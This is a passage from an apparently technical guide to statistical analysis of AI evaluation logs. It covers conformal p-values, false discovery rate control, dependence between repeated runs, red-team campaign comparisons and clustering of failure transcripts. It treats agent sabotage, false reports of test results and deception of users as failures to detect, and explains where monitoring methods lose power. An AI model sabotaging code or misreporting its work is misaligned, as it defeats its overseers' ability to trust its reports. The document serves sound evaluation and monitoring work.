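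For a plain count, a formula gives the same answer as shuffling. Shuffling is more useful when the analyst compares something that has no convenient formula, such as the 90th percentile of the number of tool calls, or the largest difference across twenty kinds of error. She can't try every possible shuffle of 4,000 transcripts, so she draws a random sample of them. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control*, give the p-value for this version as one plus the number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one, divided by one plus the total number of shuffles. This p-value is valid for any number of shuffles, but 999 shuffles can't produce one below 0.001. An analyst with many candidates may need far more shuffles, which takes a lot of computation.

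The test assumes that the transcripts are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Repeated runs of the same task can break this assumption. If one task fails in all ten of the new model's runs, those ten failures are not independent, but shuffling transcripts individually spreads them across both labels. The shuffled counts then vary too little, and the p-value is too small. Section 4 explains how to shuffle blocks of transcripts instead.

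A small p-value also doesn't show why the logs differ. If a software library changed between the two evaluations, or if the judge mislabels one model's outputs more often because of their style, the test may reject the null hypothesis even though both models fail equally often.

### Scoring single transcripts against a reference

A permutation test compares two whole logs. The analyst can flag individual transcripts with conformal p-values, which need a score that is higher for more abnormal transcripts. The score could be the number of tool calls, a judge's rating of oddness, or the output of a classifier trained on normal transcripts.

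Suppose she trains a classifier on 1,001 of the earlier model's 2,000 transcripts and keeps the other 999 as the reference sample. She needs the split because a classifier tends to rate its own training examples as too normal, and new transcripts would look abnormal beside them. She then scores every transcript and computes, for each new one:

p = (1 + number of reference transcripts that score at least as high) / (999 + 1)

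If 11 reference transcripts score at least as high, the p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012.

The formula comes from ranking a new transcript together with the 999 reference transcripts. If the new transcript is exchangeable with them and no scores tie, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Its p-value is 0.012 or less only if it ranks in the top 12, which has probability 12/1,000. The "one plus" in the formula counts the new transcript itself. Without it, a transcript that outscored the whole reference would have a p-value of zero, which would imply far more certainty than 999 transcripts can support.

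The p-values are valid however the scores are distributed. They are valid even if the classifier is useless, though they then have no power. A single p-value doesn't require independence either. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls exchangeability the fundamental property that conformal methods need and notes that it is weaker than independent sampling from one distribution.

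Tied scores make the p-values larger than necessary. If a judge rates oddness from 0 to 10 and gives 40 of the 999 reference transcripts a 10, no new transcript can have a p-value below 0.041. Using a finer scale or adding a little random noise to break the ties avoids this.

### One reference, many p-values

All the conformal p-values from one log depend on the same reference. If the reference happens to contain few odd transcripts, every new transcript looks a little more abnormal than it should, and all the p-values are too small. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* gives the exact correlation between the p-values of two normal transcripts as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of reference transcripts. In this example, it is about 0.001.

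Such a tiny correlation still matters when a test adds up evidence from thousands of transcripts, which is why Fisher's test for the log as a whole fails. At a nominal error rate of 5%, its actual error rate is about 20.5% when the log is three times as large as the reference, and it approaches 50% as the log grows.

BH is more reliable here because this dependence is the positive kind that Benjamini and Yekutieli allow. A larger p-value for one normal transcript suggests that the reference contains many high scores, which makes the other p-values larger too. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that conformal p-values meet the formal condition, so BH has the same FDR limit as it does for independent tests. Storey's estimate generally requires independent tests, but its guarantee also holds for these p-values.

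The proof assumes that the normal transcripts are independent of one another and of the reference, but the abnormal ones may depend on each other in any way. Ten runs of the same task are therefore a problem mainly when they are normal, because they may all look slightly odd for the same harmless reason.

### An average over references

The FDR guarantee holds on average over all the reference samples the analyst might have drawn, but she has only one. With 999 transcripts in each sample and a cut-off of 0.01, the false alarm rate for normal transcripts averages 1% across samples. The rate lies between 0.5% and 1.6% for about nine samples in ten, and exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of samples. An analyst whose sample gives a high rate will keep getting too many false alarms for as long as she uses that sample.

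*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* offers a correction that raises each p-value. The analyst chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the corrected p-values are valid for at least 90% of possible reference samples. With 1,000 reference transcripts, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, to about 0.0046.

The paper's experiments on standard outlier-detection datasets show the size of this drawback. The target FDR in the following table is 0.20. "Unlucky" is the 90th percentile of FDR, which about one in ten combinations of training and reference data exceeded. Power is the average share of true outliers found.

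| Dataset | Average FDR, ordinary | Unlucky FDR, ordinary | Unlucky FDR, corrected | Power, ordinary | Power, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.196 | 0.228 | 0.198 | 98% | 98% |
| Credit card | 0.191 | 0.228 | 0.202 | 68% | 61% |
| Digits | 0.202 | 0.266 | 0.173 | 42% | 10% |
| Mammography | 0.187 | 0.286 | 0.170 | 18% | 6% |

The correction loses almost no power when the outliers are obvious, but most of it when they are subtle. For a first pass through a log, where people will read the flagged transcripts anyway, the ordinary p-values are usually the better choice. If one reference sample will be used for a year of monitoring, it is worth collecting a larger one, because that reduces the effect of luck with less loss of power than the correction.

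### How small a p-value can get

With 999 reference transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, however extreme the transcript. This becomes a serious limit in a large log. Suppose the evaluation grows to 10,000 transcripts. BH at 0.10 compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.10/10,000, or i × 0.00001, and this limit doesn't reach 0.001 until i = 100. BH therefore can't report fewer than 100 transcripts. To report exactly 100, it needs all of them to tie at the minimum by outscoring the whole reference. (A longer list can include slightly larger p-values: 200 transcripts at or below 0.002 would also pass.)

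Suppose 60 of the 10,000 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and outscore every reference transcript. About ten normal transcripts will also do so by chance, so about 70 transcripts will have the smallest possible p-value. That is too few for BH to report any of them. With the corrected p-values from the previous section, the smallest possible p-value rises to about 0.0046, and BH would need about 460 transcripts at that value to report them.

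A larger reference lowers the floor. To report a list of 60, the analyst needs at least 1,666 reference transcripts, and to report a single transcript she needs 99,999. She can also narrow the search, for example to the 500 transcripts in which the agent edited a test file. If the smallest possible p-value stays the same, BH could then report as few as five. But she must restrict the reference in the same way, because otherwise the comparison may only show that agents rarely edit test files in the reference. Restricting the reference also makes it smaller, which raises the floor again.

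An empty list from BH doesn't mean that the 70 transcripts are harmless, and a person can read them all in about a day and a half. Conformal methods assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, so they can be weak when a few outliers are extreme, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* acknowledges. A conformal p-value uses only a transcript's rank relative to the reference, whereas a method that assumed a shape could use the size of the gap between them.

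### Testing groups of transcripts

The smallest possible p-value is much lower for a set of transcripts than for a single transcript. Lee and colleagues compare several groups with one shared reference to find which groups differ. For each group, the analyst picks a quantile in advance, such as the median, and finds where that quantile of the group's scores falls among the reference scores. If the group and the reference were exchangeable, every way of interleaving their scores would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of interleavings that place the group's quantile at least as high among the reference scores as observed.

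If a group of ten transcripts is compared with 99 reference transcripts, and the group's fifth-lowest score is above 89 of the reference scores and below the other ten, the group's p-value is about 0.0006. A single transcript with that score would have a p-value of 0.11. The group is strong evidence because at least six of its ten transcripts score that high, when only about one would be expected to by chance.

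Lee and colleagues prove that these p-values also have the positive dependence that BH needs. They assume that the groups are independent of one another, no scores tie, and the score was not built from the same data. In simulations with 100 reference observations and groups of 30 to 50, the FDR stayed at the proven limit. Power on normally distributed data was close to that of a test that assumes normality. A simpler method that drew one observation at random from each group often had low power.

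They also applied the method to a trial of a hepatitis C treatment with 844 patients. They divided the patients by age, sex and body mass index, took the largest group as the reference, and looked for groups in which the treatment had a larger effect on platelet counts. At an FDR of 0.10, the method selected 6 of the 25 other groups with the lower quartile, 5 with the median and 9 with the upper quartile. The three lists overlap only partly, so which groups are selected depends on the quantile used.

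In an evaluation log, the groups could be programming languages or types of user. Tasks are a poor choice when all groups share one reference. Ten runs of a database task may differ from a reference drawn from all 200 tasks simply because database work looks different. A fair comparison would use the earlier model's ten runs of the same task. With ten transcripts on each side, the smallest p-value the fifth-lowest score can give is 0.0054, so BH at 0.10 over 200 tasks reports either no tasks or at least 11.

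### How many are abnormal, and how many flags are false

When the individual signals are too weak for BH to flag any transcript, the analyst can still use the lower bound on the number of outliers from Magnani and colleagues. The bound comes from closed testing, in which the analyst, in principle, tests every subset of the log against the null hypothesis that it contains no outliers. Suppose the log has 100 transcripts, and the test rejects this hypothesis for every subset of 93 or more but not for at least one subset of 92. If each test has a 10% error rate, she can say with 90% confidence that at least eight transcripts are outliers.

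If only seven were abnormal, the other 93 would form a subset with no outliers, and the test would have wrongly rejected it, an error with a probability of at most 10%. The bound is wrong only if the test wrongly rejects the set of all normal transcripts, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for the many other subsets. For the same reason, she can look at the log before choosing which part of it to bound.

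Testing every subset of 100 transcripts would be impossible in practice, but shortcuts give the same answer for several common tests. The guarantee requires that scores for the reference and normal transcripts be exchangeable, and that the test be valid for exchangeable scores. Magnani and colleagues tried the method on test sets of 10,000 simulated particle collisions and report that its lower bounds were much more informative than the number of collisions BH could identify individually.

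A lower bound on the number of outliers in a flagged set gives an upper bound on the set's false discovery proportion (FDP). If an analyst flags 100 transcripts and at least 70 are outliers, the FDP is at most 30%. Unlike the FDR, the FDP describes the particular log being analysed. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives bounds that hold for every possible cut-off at once, so they remain valid if the analyst changes the cut-off after seeing the results.

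Their method relies on the ranks of the scores. If the normal transcripts are exchangeable with the reference and no scores tie, the joint distribution of their p-values depends only on how many transcripts there are. The analyst can therefore replace the scores with random numbers, compute the p-values, and repeat this many times to see how many false flags each cut-off tends to produce. She then draws a curve that lies above the false-flag counts at every cut-off in, for example, 90% of repetitions. To get the bound on the FDP at each cut-off, she divides the curve's value there by the number of transcripts she flagged in the real data.

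If an analyst has 999 reference transcripts and 2,000 new ones, and fixes a cut-off of 0.01 in advance, chance alone would produce 20 flags on average and no more than 30 in about 90% of cases. If she gets 100 flags, she can say with 90% confidence that at most 30 are false. With a perfectly known null distribution, that bound would be 26. It is higher here because the reference sample is finite. A bound that holds for all cut-offs at once is even looser at most of them.

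Song and colleagues tighten the curve by using the fact that each extra flag can add at most one false flag. If at most 5 of the first 50 flags are false, at most 55 of the first 100 are, even if the curve allows 60. They also use the number of large p-values to set an upper limit on how many transcripts can be normal. Their bounds were tighter than earlier ones based on general inequalities. In an experiment on pairs of drugs and biological targets, where the correct answers were known, the bounds were consistently above the true FDP.

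### When the reference contains failures

So far we have assumed that the reference contains no sabotage. Suppose instead that 10 of the 999 reference transcripts contain sabotage and score as high as the sabotage in the new log. A new case that scores below those ten but above the rest has a p-value of 0.011 instead of 0.001. In the log of 10,000 transcripts, BH would need 1,100 transcripts with that p-value before it reported any of them.

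Failures in the reference sample tend to hide real failures in the logs being tested rather than create false alarms, because their high scores make every p-value larger. If the reference comes from an earlier model and the question is whether the new model is worse, the old failures belong in the comparison. If the analyst wants to find all sabotage, they are contamination, and a classifier trained on similar transcripts may also have learned to treat sabotage as normal.

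Analysts can clean a contaminated reference sample by reading the highest-scoring transcripts and removing those that contain failures, but removing harmless ones too does more harm than the contamination. Suppose an analyst discards the ten highest-scoring reference transcripts when only four contain failures. The new log contains harmless transcripts as odd as the other six, and these now score higher than everything left in the reference sample. About 70 normal transcripts in 10,000 will get the minimum p-value, instead of about ten. If the log also contains 35 real failures, BH reports about 105 transcripts, two thirds of them harmless. Reviewers should therefore remove a transcript only if it contains a failure, not just because it looks strange.

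### When the tasks or the scaffold differ

A reference sample collected under different conditions creates false alarms that BH does not prevent. Suppose a developer adds a planning step to the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and every new transcript is longer than it would have been before. If the score rises with length, perhaps 5% of acceptable transcripts will score higher than every reference transcript. Then 500 of the 10,000 get the minimum p-value, and BH flags all of them.

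The most reliable solution is to run the earlier model again in the new scaffold and on the new tasks. If only the mix of tasks has changed, weighting the reference transcripts can help, and Angelopoulos and colleagues devote a chapter to weighted conformal methods. Suppose coding tasks make up 20% of the reference but 60% of the new log. The analyst gives each coding transcript in the reference a weight of 3 and each non-coding transcript a weight of 0.5 to match the new log's mix. Weighting assumes that normal work on a coding task looks the same in both logs. It can't help with a kind of task that the reference lacks, or with a new scaffold that changes every transcript.

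The analyst can check the match with a small set of transcripts from the new conditions that people have read and found nothing wrong with. If the reference fits, about ten of 200 such transcripts should have p-values of 0.05 or less. If 40 do, the reference doesn't fit, and changing the FDR level won't correct the mismatch.

### Taking the null from the log itself

The statistician Bradley Efron proposed a method that doesn't need a matching reference sample. If there is no real effect in most of the tests in a large search, the bulk of their results shows what chance produces under the actual conditions. Efron called the distribution estimated from those results an empirical null.

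To estimate an empirical null, the analyst usually converts each test result to a z-score, which in theory follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the null hypothesis holds. She then fits a normal curve to the central peak of the z-scores and uses that curve's mean and standard deviation instead. For example, a candidate with a z-score of 3 has a one-sided p-value of 0.0013 under the theoretical distribution. If the central peak is centered at 0 but has a standard deviation of 1.5, the candidate is only two standard deviations from the mean, and its p-value is 0.023. A wide peak is common when transcripts depend on one another, because the usual formulas then understate how much the counts vary. A mean other than zero can reflect a general shift, such as a judge that has become slightly stricter.

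The same adjustment can hide real failures. If the new model deceives users slightly more often in most kinds of task, the whole peak moves, and the change counts as normal under the empirical null. The method also needs at least hundreds of tests, most of them with no real effect. The 200 candidates in the running example are a poor basis for it because the judge proposed them for looking suspicious in the same log. A fixed list of error types, written before the evaluation and tested on every task, would work better.

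An empirical null can also give p-values far below 1/1,000, because the fitted curve extends beyond the observed data. Those p-values are reliable only if the tail is normal. Tool-call counts and transcript lengths often have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the curve may give tiny p-values for transcripts that are merely long.

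## Dependence between transcripts

Repeated runs of one badly worded task tend to fail together, so a log of 2,000 transcripts usually contains fewer than 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. A block is a set of transcripts that depend on one another, such as ten runs of the same task. Most tests treat every transcript as independent unless the analyst specifies each transcript's block.

### Where the dependence comes from

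Repeated runs of one task are the most common source of dependence. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question and measured ρ, the correlation between two runs of the same question. At ρ = 0, two runs of one question are no more alike than runs of different questions, and at ρ = 1, every run of a question ends the same way. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often need several tools, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty. On FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. These figures measure correlation in whether answers were correct, and a rarer behaviour, such as falsely reporting test results, may have a different ρ, so the analyst should estimate it from her own log.

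Prompts made from one template also tend to succeed or fail together. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a ρ of about 0.74 between variants of the same school mathematics question, but a typical ρ of 0.037 between programming tasks from the same code repository.

In red-teaming, an auditor who finds a prompt that works will usually write more like it, so many of the recorded failures come from variations on one early prompt.

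A broken environment can spoil many runs at once. If a test server goes down for an hour, every run in that hour may fail, whatever its task. The runs from that hour then form a block that overlaps the blocks formed by tasks.

Agents that exchange messages can pass on a trick or a mistake, so all the transcripts from such a group belong to one block. If every agent in the evaluation reads the same message board, the whole log is a single block.

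### Why the p-values are too small

The design effect is the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of a count. For blocks of m transcripts it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two transcripts in the same block. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a short proof. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Ten runs of a task have ten variances and 90 ordered pairs, and each pair contributes ρ times the variance of one run. With ρ = 0.3, the total is 10 + 90 × 0.3 = 37 times the variance of one run, compared with 10 for independent runs.

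The design effect is therefore 3.7, so the 2,000 transcripts carry about as much information as 2,000/3.7, or 540, independent ones. A ρ of 0.3 means that failures are quite concentrated. For example, ρ would be about 0.3 if the new model failed 60 times, with all the failures on 19 tasks that it fails about a third of the time and none on the other 181.

Suppose the new model fails in 60 of its 2,000 transcripts and the earlier model in 30 of its 2,000. A test that treats the transcripts as independent gives z = 3.2 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.001. Dependence multiplies the variance by 3.7, and therefore the standard error by 1.92, which reduces z to 1.7 and raises the p-value to about 0.10.

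No FDR procedure corrects this, because all of them need valid p-values. Suppose none of the 200 candidates is real and each has a design effect of 3.7. At a cut-off of 0.05, about 31% of the uncorrected tests would give a false alarm, or 62 candidates instead of ten. The strictest BH threshold at an FDR level of 0.10 is 0.0005, and on average 14 candidates would have p-values below it. About eight would have p-values below the strictest BY threshold.

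*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) described how dependence between questions affects standard errors in language-model evaluations and measured the effect on Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which treats questions as independent. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

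A small ρ can still matter in a large block. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 25 prompts per template with a ρ of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. When blocks differ in size, Kish's approximation uses their average size, but this greatly underestimates the design effect if one block is much larger than the rest. If a server fault affects 1,000 of 2,000 transcripts and the rest form 100 blocks of ten, the average block has about 20 transcripts, which gives an estimated design effect of 6.6 at ρ = 0.3. The true figure is about 152, because half of the transcripts are in the large block.

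Extra runs of the same tasks add little. With ρ = 0.3, running each of the 200 tasks 100 times instead of ten produces 20,000 transcripts, worth about 650 independent ones. No number of runs would bring the total above 200/0.3, or 667. Using 1,000 tasks with two runs each, by contrast, makes the original 2,000 transcripts worth about 1,540. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a fixed budget: run as many different tasks as possible before repeating any. (They also print the standard error formula for independent runs, which is too small for repeated ones.)

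The analyst also has to keep the numerator and denominator in the same unit. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. Four out of 328 is a usable failure rate for prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The analyst can't calculate the rate for responses, which are what users receive, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

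### Restoring the pairing

The corrected p-value of 0.10 is also flawed because it treats the two logs as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks, when both models attempted the same 200. A task that is hard for both models adds failures to both counts, and those failures cancel when the analyst takes the difference.

How much they cancel depends on c, the correlation across tasks between the two models' true failure rates. If both models have the same ρ and similar overall rates, the design effect for the difference is 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρc. The table below applies this formula to a comparison of 60 failures with 30.

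| Agreement between the models, c | Design effect for the difference | z | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 0.0001 |

With perfect agreement the design effect is below 1, so even the naive test was too cautious. *Who Gets Named* (2026) shows dependence both reducing and increasing precision in one dataset. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and ρ within a prompt was 0.258. For an overall rate, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. For comparisons between models, the shared prompts made the estimates more precise, so the usual design effect would have increased the standard errors when they should have been reduced.

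An analyst rarely knows c, but she doesn't need it if she works with the difference between the two models on each task. The totals are not enough, as two invented pairs of logs show. In both pairs, the new model fails 60 times and the earlier one 30 times. All 30 extra failures occur on tasks where the earlier model never failed, and the two models fail equally often on every other task. In the first pair, the scattered logs, the extra failures occur on 30 tasks, one on each. In the second pair, the concentrated logs, they occur on three tasks that the new model fails in all ten runs.

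### Standard errors and resampling by block

Miller's formula for a standard error by block comes down to simple arithmetic on these differences:

1. For each task, subtract the earlier model's failures from the new model's.
2. Subtract the average difference, here 30/200 = 0.15, from each result.
3. Square the results, add them up and take the square root. This is the standard error of the total difference.
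4. Divide the total difference, 30, by this standard error to get z.

The standard error is 5.0 for the scattered logs (z = 5.9) and 17.2 for the concentrated logs (z = 1.7, p ≈ 0.08). The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements paired and block-adjusted comparisons of this kind.

Resampling whole tasks is more flexible because, like shuffling, it doesn't need a formula. The analyst draws 200 tasks at random from the 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She keeps all 20 transcripts of each task she draws, computes the difference between the models, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single transcripts instead would separate transcripts that belong to the same task. In *Who Gets Named*, that mistake made the intervals about a third too narrow.

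Both methods estimate the variation between blocks from the blocks in the log, so they fail when the log has few blocks. Qiu tested this by repeatedly drawing 100 mathematics problems from different numbers of templates and counting how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true score.

| Templates × problems from each | Ordinary interval | Resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
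| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

On programming tasks, resampling whole repositories gave intervals with 82% coverage with four repositories and 53% with two. With one repository, coverage was 0% because every resample is the same repository, so the interval has no width. The wild bootstrap by block is a popular variant for small numbers of blocks, but according to *Randomization Inference* (2024), it appears to be valid in such cases only when the blocks have rather similar explanatory variables.

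Qiu proposes taking ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics problems with repeated templates, and to 94% or 95% on the programming tasks. But ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Across 129 programming systems it mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073, so a value that suits a typical system may be wrong for a new one. The correction also failed when estimating the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with ten templates was only 76%. Red-team studies use a similar score when they count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works.

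### Swapping labels task by task

A permutation test can preserve both the blocks and the pairing. For each task, the analyst flips a coin and, on heads, swaps the labels "new" and "old" between the two sets of ten transcripts, keeping each set whole. She repeats this many times and computes the p-value as in an ordinary permutation test, counting large differences in either direction. If the models had attempted different tasks, she would shuffle the labels among whole tasks instead.

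For the scattered logs, only two of the 2³⁰ possible patterns on the 30 relevant tasks give an absolute difference of 30 or more, so the p-value is about 0.000000002. For the concentrated logs, only three tasks are relevant, so there are eight possible patterns. Two of them are as extreme as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.25.

For the same concentrated logs, the standard error by block gave a p-value of 0.08. This method relies on a normal approximation, which seems safe with 200 tasks but is poor when all the evidence comes from three. Evidence about rare failures often comes from only a few tasks, so an analyst should count the tasks on which the models differ as well as the tasks in the log. Swapping can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.05 unless the models differ on at least six tasks.

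With only 8 tasks in the whole evaluation, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. That may be enough for one planned comparison. But in a search with 200 candidates, BH at 0.10 would report none unless at least 16 reached this minimum.

If three tasks never failed in ten runs of the old model but failed in all ten runs of the new one, that is strong evidence that the new model does worse on those three tasks. If the runs of a task are otherwise independent, shuffling the 20 transcripts of one such task between the models gives a p-value of about 0.00001. It remains uncertain whether the new model would fail more often on other tasks of the same kind. Miller's standard errors address this uncertainty because they treat the test questions as a random draw from a larger population. A team that only wants to know whether a fixed test suite has got worse can shuffle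 within tasks, but a claim about the model's general tendency requires shuffling whole tasks as blocks. Shuffling within tasks would also give a misleadingly small p-value if a server fault spoiled all ten of the new model's runs.

The right block therefore depends on what would change if someone repeated the evaluation. Qiu grouped 500 mathematics problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. The design effect roughly predicted how much scores varied when each test set drew a few of these groups at random. But when every test set had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. Accurate predictions from the design effect in one evaluation therefore don't prove that the groups are a source of dependence in another.

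### Multilevel models

A multilevel model describes the blocks explicitly by giving each task its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution. The model estimates that distribution together with the difference between the two AI systems. It can include several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within templates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends models of this family for benchmark results, partly because they also estimate each item's difficulty and show where the variance comes from.

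The estimate for each task also draws on data from the rest of the log. If the average failure rate is 3%, ρ is 0.3 and the task rates follow a beta distribution (the choice in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2025), a task that failed once in ten runs gets an estimated rate of 8.7% instead of 10%, and one that failed every time gets 82%. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that this partial pooling keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Part of that stability comes from the prior distributions the analyst chooses, which can largely determine the answer when there are few blocks. The analyst also has to check that the fitting algorithm has converged.

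Leaving out a level can also undo the correction. For questions that come in groups, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses one random term for the group and another for the question within it. The question term accounts for the pairing, and a statistical model with only the group term loses most of the gain in precision. With repeated runs, the analyst needs a further term that lets the gap between the two AI systems vary from task to task. Without it, the gap is assumed to be constant, and logs concentrated in a few tasks count as strong evidence about tasks in general. Even with it, a bell-shaped distribution of gaps fits badly when three tasks always fail and the others don't change.

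All these methods require the analyst to know which transcripts belong to the same block. If nobody recorded the templates, the analyst can try to infer the blocks. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and assumes that prompts in the same group have the same success rate. This may recover the templates, but it can't detect that two unrelated prompts ran on the same faulty server. Recording each run's template, server, start time and random seed is easier and more reliable.

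### Attacks that build on earlier attacks

Suppose an auditor tries ten ideas for making a model sabotage code, and one works. She writes 90 variations of it, and half of those work. Her log shows 46 failures in 100 attempts. An equally skilled auditor who didn't think of that idea might record none in 100. Neither figure estimates how often the model would sabotage code in ordinary use, because users don't choose their prompts based on what made the model fail last time. Adjusting for a design effect can't fix this, because it only widens the interval around the estimate, and here the estimate itself depends on the auditor's search.

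*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that a threat model must define. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have, and the conditions they work under. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the measurements are valid. Comparing one model's rate after a single attempt with another's after 50 is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

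Evaluators can still make several comparisons, including one between whole campaigns. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, and requires each repetition to start afresh with a different operator or seed and no shared information. Suppose an evaluator runs ten such campaigns against each model with the same budget, and finds sabotage in nine campaigns against the new model but only three against the earlier one. Shuffling the model labels across the 20 campaigns gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. The result applies to that kind of attacker with that budget.

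An evaluator can also restore the pairing by replaying a fixed set of attacks on both models and treating each family of related attacks as a block. The attacks shouldn't come from a search against only one of the two models. If the evaluator kept the prompts that broke the earlier model, that model will look worse on them even if both are equally vulnerable. Developing the attacks against a third model reduces this bias, but some of it can remain if the third model resembles one of the two.

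A red-teaming campaign that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found the failure in a model that has it and would seldom have reported one in an acceptable model. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure reports a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so an empty result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the procedure reports a failure in 85% of acceptable models, an empty result divides those odds by only 1.5. Measuring the rate for unsafe models requires a positive control, a model already known to have the failure. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red-teaming finds the failure in them.

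## Grouping failures into types and testing the groups

The 200 candidates in the running example came from a judge that read the log and wrote down what stood out. Analysts can also produce candidates with clustering, slice search or other methods. The method determines how many candidates there are, how much they overlap, and whether an ordinary test on the same log is valid.

### Ways of producing candidates

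Many pipelines group transcripts by meaning. A model converts each transcript, or a summary of it, into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm groups transcripts whose embeddings are close together. A language model then names each cluster and can also group the names into a hierarchy, for example by placing "reports tests it never ran" and "claims to have saved a missing file" under "false claims about its own work".

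Slice search starts from recorded properties, such as the length of the input. Repantis and colleagues describe two tools that look for combinations of properties with high error rates. SliceFinder applies alpha-investing as it searches, and SliceLine uses linear algebra to cover many combinations quickly. The number of combinations grows fast. With 20 yes/no properties, requiring one to three of them to be present or absent gives 9,920 combinations, and a correction for multiple testing has to cover them all.

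Domino searches an embedding for regions where errors concentrate, so nobody has to list the properties first. But it uses the errors to find the regions, so a high error rate inside a region is partly a result of the search.

Language models can also write hypotheses directly. An analyst shows a model some failed and some successful transcripts, asks what distinguishes them, and has a judge check each hypothesis against the rest of the log.

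A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents a model's internal activity, or an embedding, as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as an apology, and the analyst can compare how often each feature is active in failed and successful transcripts. If she fixes the list before opening the log, she knows exactly how many features she is testing. But with 20,000 features, BH's strictest p-value threshold at a false discovery rate of 0.10 is 0.000005, and someone still has to work out what each reported feature means.

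### One pipeline, step by step

A guide for developers from OpenAI shows a complete clustering pipeline. The log comes from 1,000 simulated car orders, each handled by a group of agents responsible for pricing, supply, compliance and other tasks. The analyst does the following:

1. Grade each run against five criteria, such as whether the evidence supports the final decision.
2. Condense each transcript into a short document that records the scenario, the handoffs between agents, any problems found and the outcome.
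3. Select the documents with some sign of trouble, embed them, and reduce the number of dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbours together.
4. Cluster them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned.
5. Label each cluster with words that are common inside it and rare elsewhere.
6. Rank the clusters by how common and how severe they are.
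7. Divide each cluster's share of the transcripts in one scenario by its share overall. This ratio is the lift.

Several of these choices determine which failures the analyst can find. Eight of the 1,000 runs crashed before the software saved a full record, so the search can't include them. The default minimum cluster size is 24 transcripts, so a failure that occurs in fewer than about 2.4% of the other 992 can't form a cluster of its own. The severity weights range only from 1 for a completed order to 3 for a failed one, so a rare but disastrous failure will usually rank below a common, minor one.

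The lift table includes any combination of cluster and scenario with at least five transcripts, and many of these will have a high lift by chance. Suppose there are ten clusters of equal size and 14 scenarios with 25 clustered transcripts each. Even if the scenario made no difference, each combination would have about a 10% chance of containing five or more transcripts, which is a lift of at least 2. About 14 of the 140 combinations would therefore reach that lift by chance. OpenAI recommends using the table as a queue for investigation, which is reasonable because a high lift alone doesn't establish a link between a cluster and a scenario.

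A significance test on the lift would not be enough, because the documents in step 2 include the scenario. The algorithm can therefore group transcripts partly by scenario, and the resulting cluster will be concentrated in that scenario by construction.

### How stable and coherent the clusters are

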